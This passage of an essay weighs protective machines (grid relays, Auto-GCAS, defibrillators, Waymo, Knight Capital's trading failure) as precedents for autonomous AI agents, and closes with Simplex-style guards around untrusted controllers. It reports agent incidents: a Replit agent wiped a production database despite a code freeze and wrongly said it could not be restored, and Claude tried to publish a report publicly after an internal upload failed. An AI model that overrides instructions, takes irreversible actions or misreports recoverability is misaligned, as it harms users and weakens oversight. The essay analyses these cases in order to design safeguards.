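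These defences have limits. Of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC analysed for 2024, 34 involved a misoperation, and Oak Ridge notes that misoperations have made most cascading blackouts worse. Incorrect settings are among the most common causes of misoperations. An engineer who misunderstands a line can put the same wrong setting into both the main relay and its backup.

The industry also reviews its mistakes. Companies report misoperations every quarter, and *PCS Misoperations Report* (Hanson, 2025) describes how a committee in the West checks the reports and flags unclear ones for correction. In Texas, companies had completed or begun corrective work for about 70% of 2025 misoperations, although they couldn't identify a cause for 17%. Across the regions NERC oversees, the misoperation rate fell from 6.4% in 2020 to 5.6% in 2024, while the rate in Texas rose slightly between 2021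 and 2025. Review evidently doesn't guarantee a lower rate, but it lets people see whether the rate is falling.

So the defenders are right that nobody should reject agents merely because they sometimes fail. But they can't use the relay's 5.6% to defend agents unless agents have the arrangements that make that figure tolerable for relays. A company could copy some of these by logging what its agents do, having someone independent count the errors, and tracing the causes. Backup would be harder to copy, because a second relay only has to measure the current on the same line, whereas a backup for an agent would have to work out what the user wanted without repeating the first agent's mistake.

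## Stopping versus acting: the cost of being wrong

An unnecessary relay trip usually does little harm, while a missed fault can wreck equipment or kill someone. Critics of the precedent argument rely on this difference. They argue that protective machines make mild mistakes because engineers build them to stop things, whereas an agent can make mistakes of any kind and size. This is roughly right about relays and reactors, but not about protective automation in general.

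### How sure a machine has to be

A machine that watches for danger can rarely be certain that the danger is real. Let p be the probability that it is. If the machine acts and there is no danger, the false action costs C_false. If it does nothing and the danger is real, the missed action costs C_miss. Leaving aside the cost of correct decisions, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. The machine should act when doing nothing is the more expensive choice:

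p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false, which gives p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a needless reactor trip costs 1 unit and missing a necessary one costs 1,000. The machine should trip the reactor whenever the probability of real danger exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At that threshold, the owner would break even with 1,000 needless trips for each one that prevented an accident.

Now suppose an agent is about to delete a database. Here p is the probability that the user wants it gone. A wrong deletion does 1,000 units of harm, and an unnecessary wait for the user to confirm does 1. The agent should delete only if p exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Even at 99% it should wait, because deleting would do 10 units of harm on average (1% of 1,000) and waiting would do about 1.

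The same formula gives very different answers for other things an agent might do. The costs in this table are invented, but their rough proportions seem reasonable:

| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly holding back | Act when the probability of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip a reactor | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Disconnect a computer that may be infected | 1 | 50 | 2% |
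| Rewrite a document whose old version is saved | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Delete a database | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

So the evidence threshold depends on the action, not on whether a relay or an agent takes it. A company could let an agent disconnect a suspect computer on thin evidence for the same reason that a reactor may trip on thin evidence. The same reasoning counts against letting an agent carry out the deletion on thin evidence.

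High thresholds are also harder to apply than low ones. A reactor's designers can choose a cautious pressure limit and accept some unnecessary shutdowns. Before deleting something, an agent has to tell a 99% chance of being right from a 99.9% chance, and Rabanser and colleagues found that models' ability to tell their successes from their failures had improved little on GAIA.

### A machine that takes the controls

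In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at almost nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him to pull up, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) took the controls. It rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder himself, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

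Auto-GCAS is a clear counterexample to the claim that protective machines only stop things. Switching something off can't make a diving jet safe, because someone or something has to fly it out of the dive.

The system has two main parts, a monitor and a controller. The monitor keeps calculating the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at once, and compares it with a stored map of ground heights plus a safety margin. The system does nothing until that path touches the margin. The controller then flies its only manoeuvre on the F-16, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the ground. Slower aircraft can't climb as steeply, so designs for them include at least three manoeuvres, and the monitor picks one. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace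 Control* (2023) points out that none of this involves machine learning.

The designers put their requirements in order of priority, and preventing collisions came last:

1. Do no harm. The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. Auto-GCAS must not act if equipment it depends on has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly.
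2. Do not interfere. It must not act during landings. The pilot can switch it off, or choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, and it must notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends.
3. Prevent collisions. It must fly the recovery when the predicted path meets the ground, and end it once the danger has passed.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide for people building open-source versions, uses the example of a faulty sensor to explain why avoiding collisions isn't the system's first priority. If the system is wrong about which way up the aircraft is, its "pull-up" could fly the aircraft into the ground. It therefore shuts itself off when it can't verify the reading, even though this leaves the pilot unprotected.

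The second priority matters because pilots turn off a machine that keeps interrupting them. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough to make them do so. C_false in the formula therefore has to include the later crashes that the system won't prevent once disabled. Hobbs and her co-authors contrast this with lift doors, which can reopen for no reason without much harm, since people can usually take the stairs.

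Both costs are so high that the formula seems to leave no good setting, so the designers chose to have the system wait. A conscious pilot who knows where the ground is will pull up at some point, so the longer a dive continues, the more likely the pilot is in trouble. To find out when pilots would pull up, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground at many angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not find an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left before even an immediate pull-up would scrape the ground.

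Testing reflected the same worry. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a failure rate below about 1 in 550, at least for dives like those in the tests. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports that the US Navy tested a similar system for its older F/A-18 fighters between 2023 and 2025, and used 16 of the 64 flights to look for needless warnings and recoveries.

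Auto-GCAS entered service in late 2014. In 2022 the Air Force credited it with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) still gives those figures. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 13 pilots saved in the 12 F-16s. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved.

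The system's maker and user counted the saves, and each one depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered in time. That judgement is hardly in doubt for unconscious pilots. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, cite research putting the total incapacity after such a blackout at 28 seconds, and the student over Arizona had lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. But the most common cause of the saves was disorientation, in which a pilot is awake but has lost track of which way is up, and some of those pilots might have recovered in time.

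### Shocks that nobody needed

An implanted defibrillator also intervenes directly. It monitors a patient's heartbeat, delivers an electric shock when it detects a rhythm that could kill within minutes, and then goes back to monitoring. Mistaken shocks are painful, and the patient is often awake for them. *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks in MADIT II* (Daubert et al., 2008) found that 83 of 719 patients, or 11.5%, had received at least one inappropriate shock. Such shocks made up nearly a third of all shock episodes in the trial. Usually the device had mistaken a fast but less dangerous rhythm for a deadly one.

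Since a missed action may mean death, the formula seems to favour a device that shocks readily. Moss and colleagues tested this on 1,500 patients in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (2012). They set some of the devices to respond only when the heart reached 200 beats a minute. Compared with conventional settings, this cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by about 79% and the risk of death by about 55%, although the number of deaths was small. Doctors had apparently underestimated the harm done by false actions, or overestimated how many of the extra treatments patients needed. The formula's result depends on the estimates of harm that people put into it, and in this case it took a large trial to correct them.

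Like a relay, Auto-GCAS and the defibrillator take bounded actions. Each action is short, is of a kind that engineers fixed beforehand, and ends when the machine returns control to the pilot or to the heart's own rhythm. Accepted protective machines are better described as taking bounded actions than as stopping things. This also helps explain what was wrong with the original MCAS, which could repeat its pushes without limit even though each one was limited.

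Autoland, an emergency system from the avionics company Garmin, only partly fits the description. If the pilot is incapacitated, it can choose an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land the aircraft, according to Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*. This takes much longer than a pull-up and involves more choices, and the system doesn't give control back in the air. But its task still has a definite end, because an aircraft stopped on a runway is in a safe state.

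*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation of the system in a real emergency, which was successful. One success is almost no evidence about a failure rate, so the case for Autoland has to come mostly from testing, and also from how bad the alternative is. When nobody on board can fly, doing nothing is close to certain death, so even a mediocre automatic landing would be better. Few people who give work to an AI agent face such a bad outcome if it does nothing.

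### When stopping spreads the damage

Stopping can also cause harm, though critics of agents tend to assume it doesn't. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its expert panel's final report in March 2026. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of oscillations on the grid, gaps in voltage control, and power plants that disconnected one after another as the voltage rose.

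Protective equipment disconnects power plants when high voltage threatens to damage them. Stopping this way is sensible for the individual plant, but some of the plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, and lines tend to push voltage up when they carry less power. Each disconnection therefore made the next one more likely. More than two gigawatts of generation disconnected in roughly 20 seconds, and the rest of the system collapsed seconds later.

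Spain's government concluded in June 2025 that some plants appeared to have disconnected improperly, while others disconnected to protect their equipment. The second group is more troubling for the view that stopping is the safe default, because the equipment at those plants worked as its owners intended and still helped to black out two countries. In the North American blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people, relays disconnected heavily loaded lines as if they were faulty, which spread the failure.

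The harm from one plant's disconnection depends on how many others disconnect in the same few seconds, which no single owner can see. An owner who sets a voltage limit probably thinks of C_false as some lost sales, and that is about right on an ordinary day, when other plants make up the difference. Agents could have a similar problem. If a hospital uses hundreds of copies of one agent to order supplies, a false alarm that is only a nuisance when it pauses one copy could leave wards without drugs if it pauses them all.

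### What an agent can undo

Most of an agent's actions create or change something, such as a file, a record, a flight booking or a message. A wrong action is less worrying when someone can reverse it, because the only harm is then the work of undoing it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study of how agents built by its customers use tools, classed only 0.8% of their actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, in which programmers routinely keep old versions of their work.

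This finding helps defenders of agents a good deal. If more than 99% of actions are reversible, most of what agents do belongs near the third row of the table, not the fourth. But if irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one, though they probably cluster in certain jobs. Many irreversible actions will also be correct, since an email to a customer is usually what the user asked for. Anthropic used a language model to classify the actions, and that model didn't always have information about what a tool was connected to.

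An action that is reversible in principle can also be permanent in practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent that ran a vending machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. It lost more than $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation 5. The gift was reversible in principle, since someone could have asked for the console back. The losses stayed small mainly because the agent controlled only a vending machine's stock and budget.

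The same type of action can also be harmless in one situation and damaging in another. For example, programmers have a command that returns a project's files to the last saved version. It does no damage if they have saved all their work, but otherwise it can destroy a day's work. Anthropic now gives its automatic check a list of unsaved changes before the agent can run such a command. The check also looks at where code is going before the agent uploads it. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public one may leak it permanently, because strangers can copy it before anyone takes it down. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the check blocked it.

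Anthropic graded the harm in agents' sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, a temporary file that nobody needs, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database, the live one that a business runs on, scores 7. A single rule for all actions that replace or remove stored data would be far too strict for the first or far too lax for the second.

Whether a mistake can be undone also changes as the agent works. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a machine that has not yet done any damage from one that can still avoid it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but no driver can stop it in time. Similarly, an agent that erases a database's backups has not destroyed any live data, and users won't notice a difference. But the next mistaken deletion will be permanent, because the backups that could have restored the data an hour earlier are gone.

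One deletion of production data is unusually well documented because the user described it publicly as it happened. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the production database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent said it was impossible, but Replit's rollback feature worked when he tried it himself.

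Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones. Given Lemkin's instructions, the probability that he wanted the deletion was close to zero, so no plausible estimate of the consequences could justify it. The agent was also wrong that nobody could undo the deletion, though that mistake might only have delayed Lemkin. An agent that wrongly assumes, before deleting data, that a backup exists makes a more harmful mistake.

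### Stopping halfway

Unlike a diving jet, an agent can usually wait without doing much harm, so pausing before a doubtful step is often the obvious choice. But pausing partway through a group of connected steps can itself do damage. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. It copies the old records, switches the shop's four web servers to the new database one at a time, and then deletes the old one. If it pauses before switching any server, the shop carries on as before, although the copy slowly goes out of date. If it pauses after switching two, even to ask a sensible question, it may cause more trouble than if it had finished the job, because half of the new orders go to each database. Staff may then ship some items twice and others never, and someone will have to merge the records by hand.

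Engineers of protective machines have dealt with this problem too. A reactor's seal-in circuits carry a trip through to completion, and Auto-GCAS holds its pull-up until the jet is on course to clear the ground, unless the pilot overrides it. Engineers could design these systems this way because they knew in advance where the action would end. An agent's safe stopping points differ from task to task, so someone has to identify them each time.

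Many databases make this easier by letting a program group several changes into a transaction, so that either all take effect or none does. An agent that stops in the middle then leaves the data as it was. This works only for changes inside the database. If the agent emails a customer to promise a refund and then stops before issuing it, the database can discard the unfinished refund, but the customer still has the email.

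## Accepted machines with wider discretion: driverless cars and automated trading

Relays, defibrillators and Auto-GCAS act briefly and then stop, but a defender of autonomous agents can point to accepted machines that run for hours. A driverless taxi works all day among cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans, without an engineer having specified how it should respond to each one. Trading software buys and sells shares throughout the trading day in a market that reacts to its orders. These are the best counterexamples to the claim that society has only ever accepted narrow machines. Whether they support autonomy for general-purpose agents depends on the terms on which society accepted them.

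### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its own analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% rarer, though this figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

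The analysis includes every crash that injured anyone, inside or outside the taxi, whoever was at fault. Waymo's researchers estimated the rate for human drivers from police crash records and mileage data in the counties where the taxis operate. They counted only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and gave more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. The estimated human rate varies widely by location, with 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

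They also raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This is probably the easiest step to dispute, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

Waymo benefits from a good result, but it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by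 city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Even this study relied on Waymo for the mileage. Companies have to report their crashes to the federal government but not how far their cars have driven. Waymo's competitors don't volunteer their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo accepts that sober drivers would be a harder comparison, but nobody has good data on how many miles they drive. Newer cars might also explain part of the difference. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this in a study of 25 million miles and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

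Waymo gives no separate result for deaths, and its cars haven't driven far enough to support one. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, because the cars have driven too few miles on them.

### The freeway restriction

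Waymo started taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars had passed signs marking closed ramps. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving. The company paused freeway rides nationwide and issued a recall, which for a driverless car usually means new software. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

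On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Separately, in San Francisco, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" because construction workers and equipment were in the closed areas. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

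Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It also announced two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

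Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not have changed its crash rate, even if the rate had covered freeways. The DMV acted because people working in those lanes could have been hurt. Cars with a good average over millions of miles can still fail repeatedly in one kind of place.

Three cars entering the same closure also looks like a shared fault in identical software. The advantage of shared software is that one correction can reach every car. Waymo finished updating how its cars respond to police hand signals on November 6, two weeks before it announced the related recall. But a correction may not work. Federal investigators are examining an update meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations under review happened after the company said it had made the change.

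### What California asked for

Driverless taxis operate on terms that someone wrote down, so their acceptance looks much more deliberate than the gradual drift in air defence.

A Waymo car may carry passengers only inside an area that regulators have approved. The DMV enlarged the Northern California area in November 2025, according to Waymo's map. Within the approved area, the car chooses its own lanes, speeds and gaps in traffic. Regulators limit where it may use this discretion but do not try to specify each choice.

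The company also needs a permit, which it earns in stages. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each stage requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for an ordinary car. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. A separate regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides who may charge passengers for driverless rides (CPUC, 2026).

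The required mileage is weak evidence of safety by itself. At the human crash rate in Waymo's analysis, a car would complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash about 83% of the time, and even a considerably worse driver would often pass. At that stage, most of the assurance has to come from the safety case. Stronger statistical evidence comes later, from the service's operation, so regulators need to keep receiving data and be able to act on it.

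California's new rules require manufacturers to report mileage, system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking as well as collisions. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. During an emergency, local officials can close an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations or driving conditions without shutting down the whole service. This power let the department close the freeways to Waymo while leaving the city streets open.

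Regulators have taken away a company's permission to run driverless cars. According to the California Assembly, Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, lost its permits to offer rides and to test without a driver. In October 2023, a human-driven car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and permit terms like California's offer little protection if a company can hide its failures.

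Driverless taxis also rely on people. A Waymo car can contact remote staff for help in understanding an unusual situation, although the car still does the driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this is "highly automated" driving with many people behind the scenes. Nobody approves each maneuver, so the taxi is unsupervised in the sense that the precedent argument requires, but it is a precedent for a machine with remote human support.

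### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading software was accepted on quite different terms, and one firm's failure to meet them nearly destroyed it.

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated what went wrong there on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

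In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When trading opened on August 1, the eighth server received customer orders with that setting and started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders had been filled.

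In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

People had opportunities to stop this. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error involving Power Peg. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. While technicians looked for the fault, the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which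 started Power Peg on those too.

Knight's staff had forty-five minutes, more than the half-hour that Britain's nuclear regulator allows operators to detect a fault and plan a response. But they had no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and under pressure they made the problem worse.

### The market access rule

The SEC already had a rule that should have prevented most of the loss. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange and lets their software trade without a person approving each order. In return, brokers must have controls designed to do the following:

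- block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- block orders that look wrong, because the price or size is out of range or they appear to duplicate earlier ones
- allow only authorised people to use the trading systems
- send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately

*Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer can't loosen them to trade faster. The broker must also keep a written description of the controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

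Knight had checks on orders before they reached the router but too few on the orders the router sent out. The SEC suggested comparing the two, which would have revealed that a couple of hundred orders were turning into millions. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups already had one for some of its strategies. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. It settled the SEC's first case under the rule for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

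Automated trading was accepted without anyone having to show that software makes fewer bad trades than people do. In its order, the SEC credits automated trading with faster execution and some lower costs, and the rule is meant to limit how much a firm can lose when the software goes wrong. This precedent could therefore support autonomy where losses are capped, as with an agent that buys office supplies within a fixed budget. The cap works even if nobody understands why the agent chose a particular item.

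Loss caps work less well when the damage falls on outsiders. During those 45 minutes, Knight made more than half of all trades in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they should have, and some got better ones. A cap on Knight's own losses protects other investors only indirectly, by stopping the trading sooner.

### Halting a whole market

Stock exchanges also have a protective machine of their own. In the United States, a market-wide halt works like this:

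1. Each day's limits depend on the previous day's closing value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The limits are falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. If the index closed at 6,000, they would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.
2. Computers compare the index with the limits throughout the trading day.
3. If the index falls 7% before 3:25 in the afternoon, all the exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% before then causes another 15-minute stop. After 3:25, neither does, because the market closes at four anyway.
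4. During a stop, investors can read the news, cancel orders and check how much money they have left. Each stock then reopens with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and finds a single price for them.
5. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

An automatic trading halt is protective automation with a clear trigger and a fixed action. Unlike a relay, it acts to give people time to think, so it is an odd precedent for removing them from decisions.

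A trading halt gives people time to think, but it doesn't guarantee that thinking will help. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% limit stopped trading on four days, and on three of them the index closed lower than it was when trading stopped. The halts didn't necessarily fail, since the news really was bad. But a badly chosen limit can add to the panic. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Because the limits were so close together, investors had a reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the second one could prevent it. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the scheme.

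A market-wide halt couldn't have saved Knight, because the index never came near a 7% fall. The fault was in Knight's own router, so it had to be stopped there.

### When better results are enough

Of the machines accepted so far, the driverless car is the most like an AI agent. It relies on learned models, works in an open setting and makes a long series of choices that nobody specified. The case for it is that it hurts fewer people than the drivers it replaces. This can justify wide discretion because engineers can check it by counting crashes, without anyone having to approve, or even understand, each choice.

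Refusing this kind of evidence can lead to avoidable harm. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Reimer, by contrast, thinks that human driving is a reasonable starting point but that driverless cars must be "magnitudes safer" for companies to expand their use. The argument for early deployment is strong for cars because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. It is much weaker for an agent that books travel, because people booking their own travel does not cause comparable harm.

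The comparison with people also requires a harm that can be counted, a known rate at which people cause it in the same work, and a task that is expected to stay much the same. Driving meets all three conditions. Injury crashes are easy to count, and the police have recorded them for decades. Driving changes slowly enough that last year's miles are a reasonable guide to next year's, although Reimer points out that Waymo's software keeps changing. Waymo pools data from different versions, but replies that most of the miles are recent and that it assesses each new release separately.

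Agent tasks differ a great deal in how well they meet these conditions:

| Task | Can someone count the harm? | Is there a comparable human rate? | Is the task stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding refunds under a written policy | Yes, by auditing a sample | Yes, if auditors check staff decisions the same way | Until the policy changes |
| Entering invoices into accounts | Yes, by comparing them with the originals | Yes, where firms already track errors | Mostly |
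| Fixing bugs in one program | Partly, since some faults appear months later | Partly, since people may get the harder bugs | Partly |
| Writing research reports | Only if someone checks the claims | Rarely | No |
| Doing whatever a user asks, with access to email and files | No single measure covers it | No | No |

A company could plausibly collect evidence like Waymo's for an agent that handles refunds and invoices. It would first have to measure its own staff's error rate, which may be awkward. About a third of injury crashes go unreported even though the law often requires reporting, and employees have less reason to record a wrong refund that nobody noticed.

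The general-purpose agent, in the last row, lacks even a standard unit for measuring its error rate. Waymo can divide its crashes by miles. An agent's developer could divide mistakes by tasks, but a task might be renaming a file or moving a payroll system, and a payroll manager would learn very little from the average over both. Even for the single activity of driving, Waymo had to adjust for neighbourhoods because the human injury rate was more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Results for particular jobs don't show that an agent is fit for every job, just as a record on city streets didn't show whether the same cars were fit for freeways.

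The comparison also depends on choosing the right alternative. A driverless taxi replaces a human driver, so human drivers are the obvious benchmark. The realistic alternative to an unsupervised agent is often the same agent with a person or another system checking its riskier steps. Suppose staff get 4% of refunds wrong, an agent working alone gets 2% wrong, and the same agent gets 1% wrong when a supervisor reviews refunds above $500. The agent's advantage over staff is a reason to use it, but to justify removing the supervisor, the company would have to show that the review costs more than the mistakes it prevents.

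## Automatic guards around a general-purpose agent

A more modest use of the precedent of protective automation is to treat the agent as the untrusted part of a system. A company can put a guard around it, something like a relay, that blocks particular actions before they do harm. The company then has to show only that the guard resembles a relay, not that the agent does.

Engineers already build protection around things they can't verify. A reactor shuts down automatically whether a pump, the control system or an operator caused the problem. Auto-GCAS protects a jet from the errors of a human pilot, whom nobody can test in every situation.

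### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the general idea in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha later illustrated it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a much faster one that is too complicated to prove correct. They can use the fast one if a small verified component supervises it. This component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

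A flight computer often can't check its answers like this, because it has no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. But it can work out whether the aircraft would still be recoverable afterwards. The Simplex design relies on that weaker check:

1. A complex controller, which nobody has been able to verify, runs the machine and proposes each command.
2. A simple, verified monitor works out where the command would leave the machine.
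3. If a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise the monitor rejects the command and the backup takes over, before the machine crosses the boundary of what the backup can handle.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the machine is safe again or, in some designs, once a person has reset the system.

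Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits of what the secondary controller could handle.

A car heading for a wall shows why the switch has to come early. If the brakes can slow the car by *a* metres per second every second, and the wall is *d* metres away, the highest speed from which it can still stop is:

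*v* = √(2*ad*)

With *a* = 8 and *d* = 50, the limit is about 28 metres per second. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers some of the distance before it starts to slow, and the limit falls to about 25.

The design therefore needs a boundary that the monitor can measure, enough time to switch, and a backup that works from wherever it takes over. Sha adds that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple parts. The calculation also has to match actual conditions, since the limit above would be far too high on ice.

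If all this holds, the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the complex controller, so engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change that controller, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This would be a great advantage for AI agents, whose developers replace the underlying model every few months. But Hobbs and colleagues don't regard such a system as a substitute for some confidence in the complex controller.

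### A standard for aircraft

Engineers call this kind of design run-time assurance, and aviation has a standard for it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to showing beforehand that a complex function is safe. ASTM wrote the standard with unmanned aircraft in mind and cautions that it will not suit every use.

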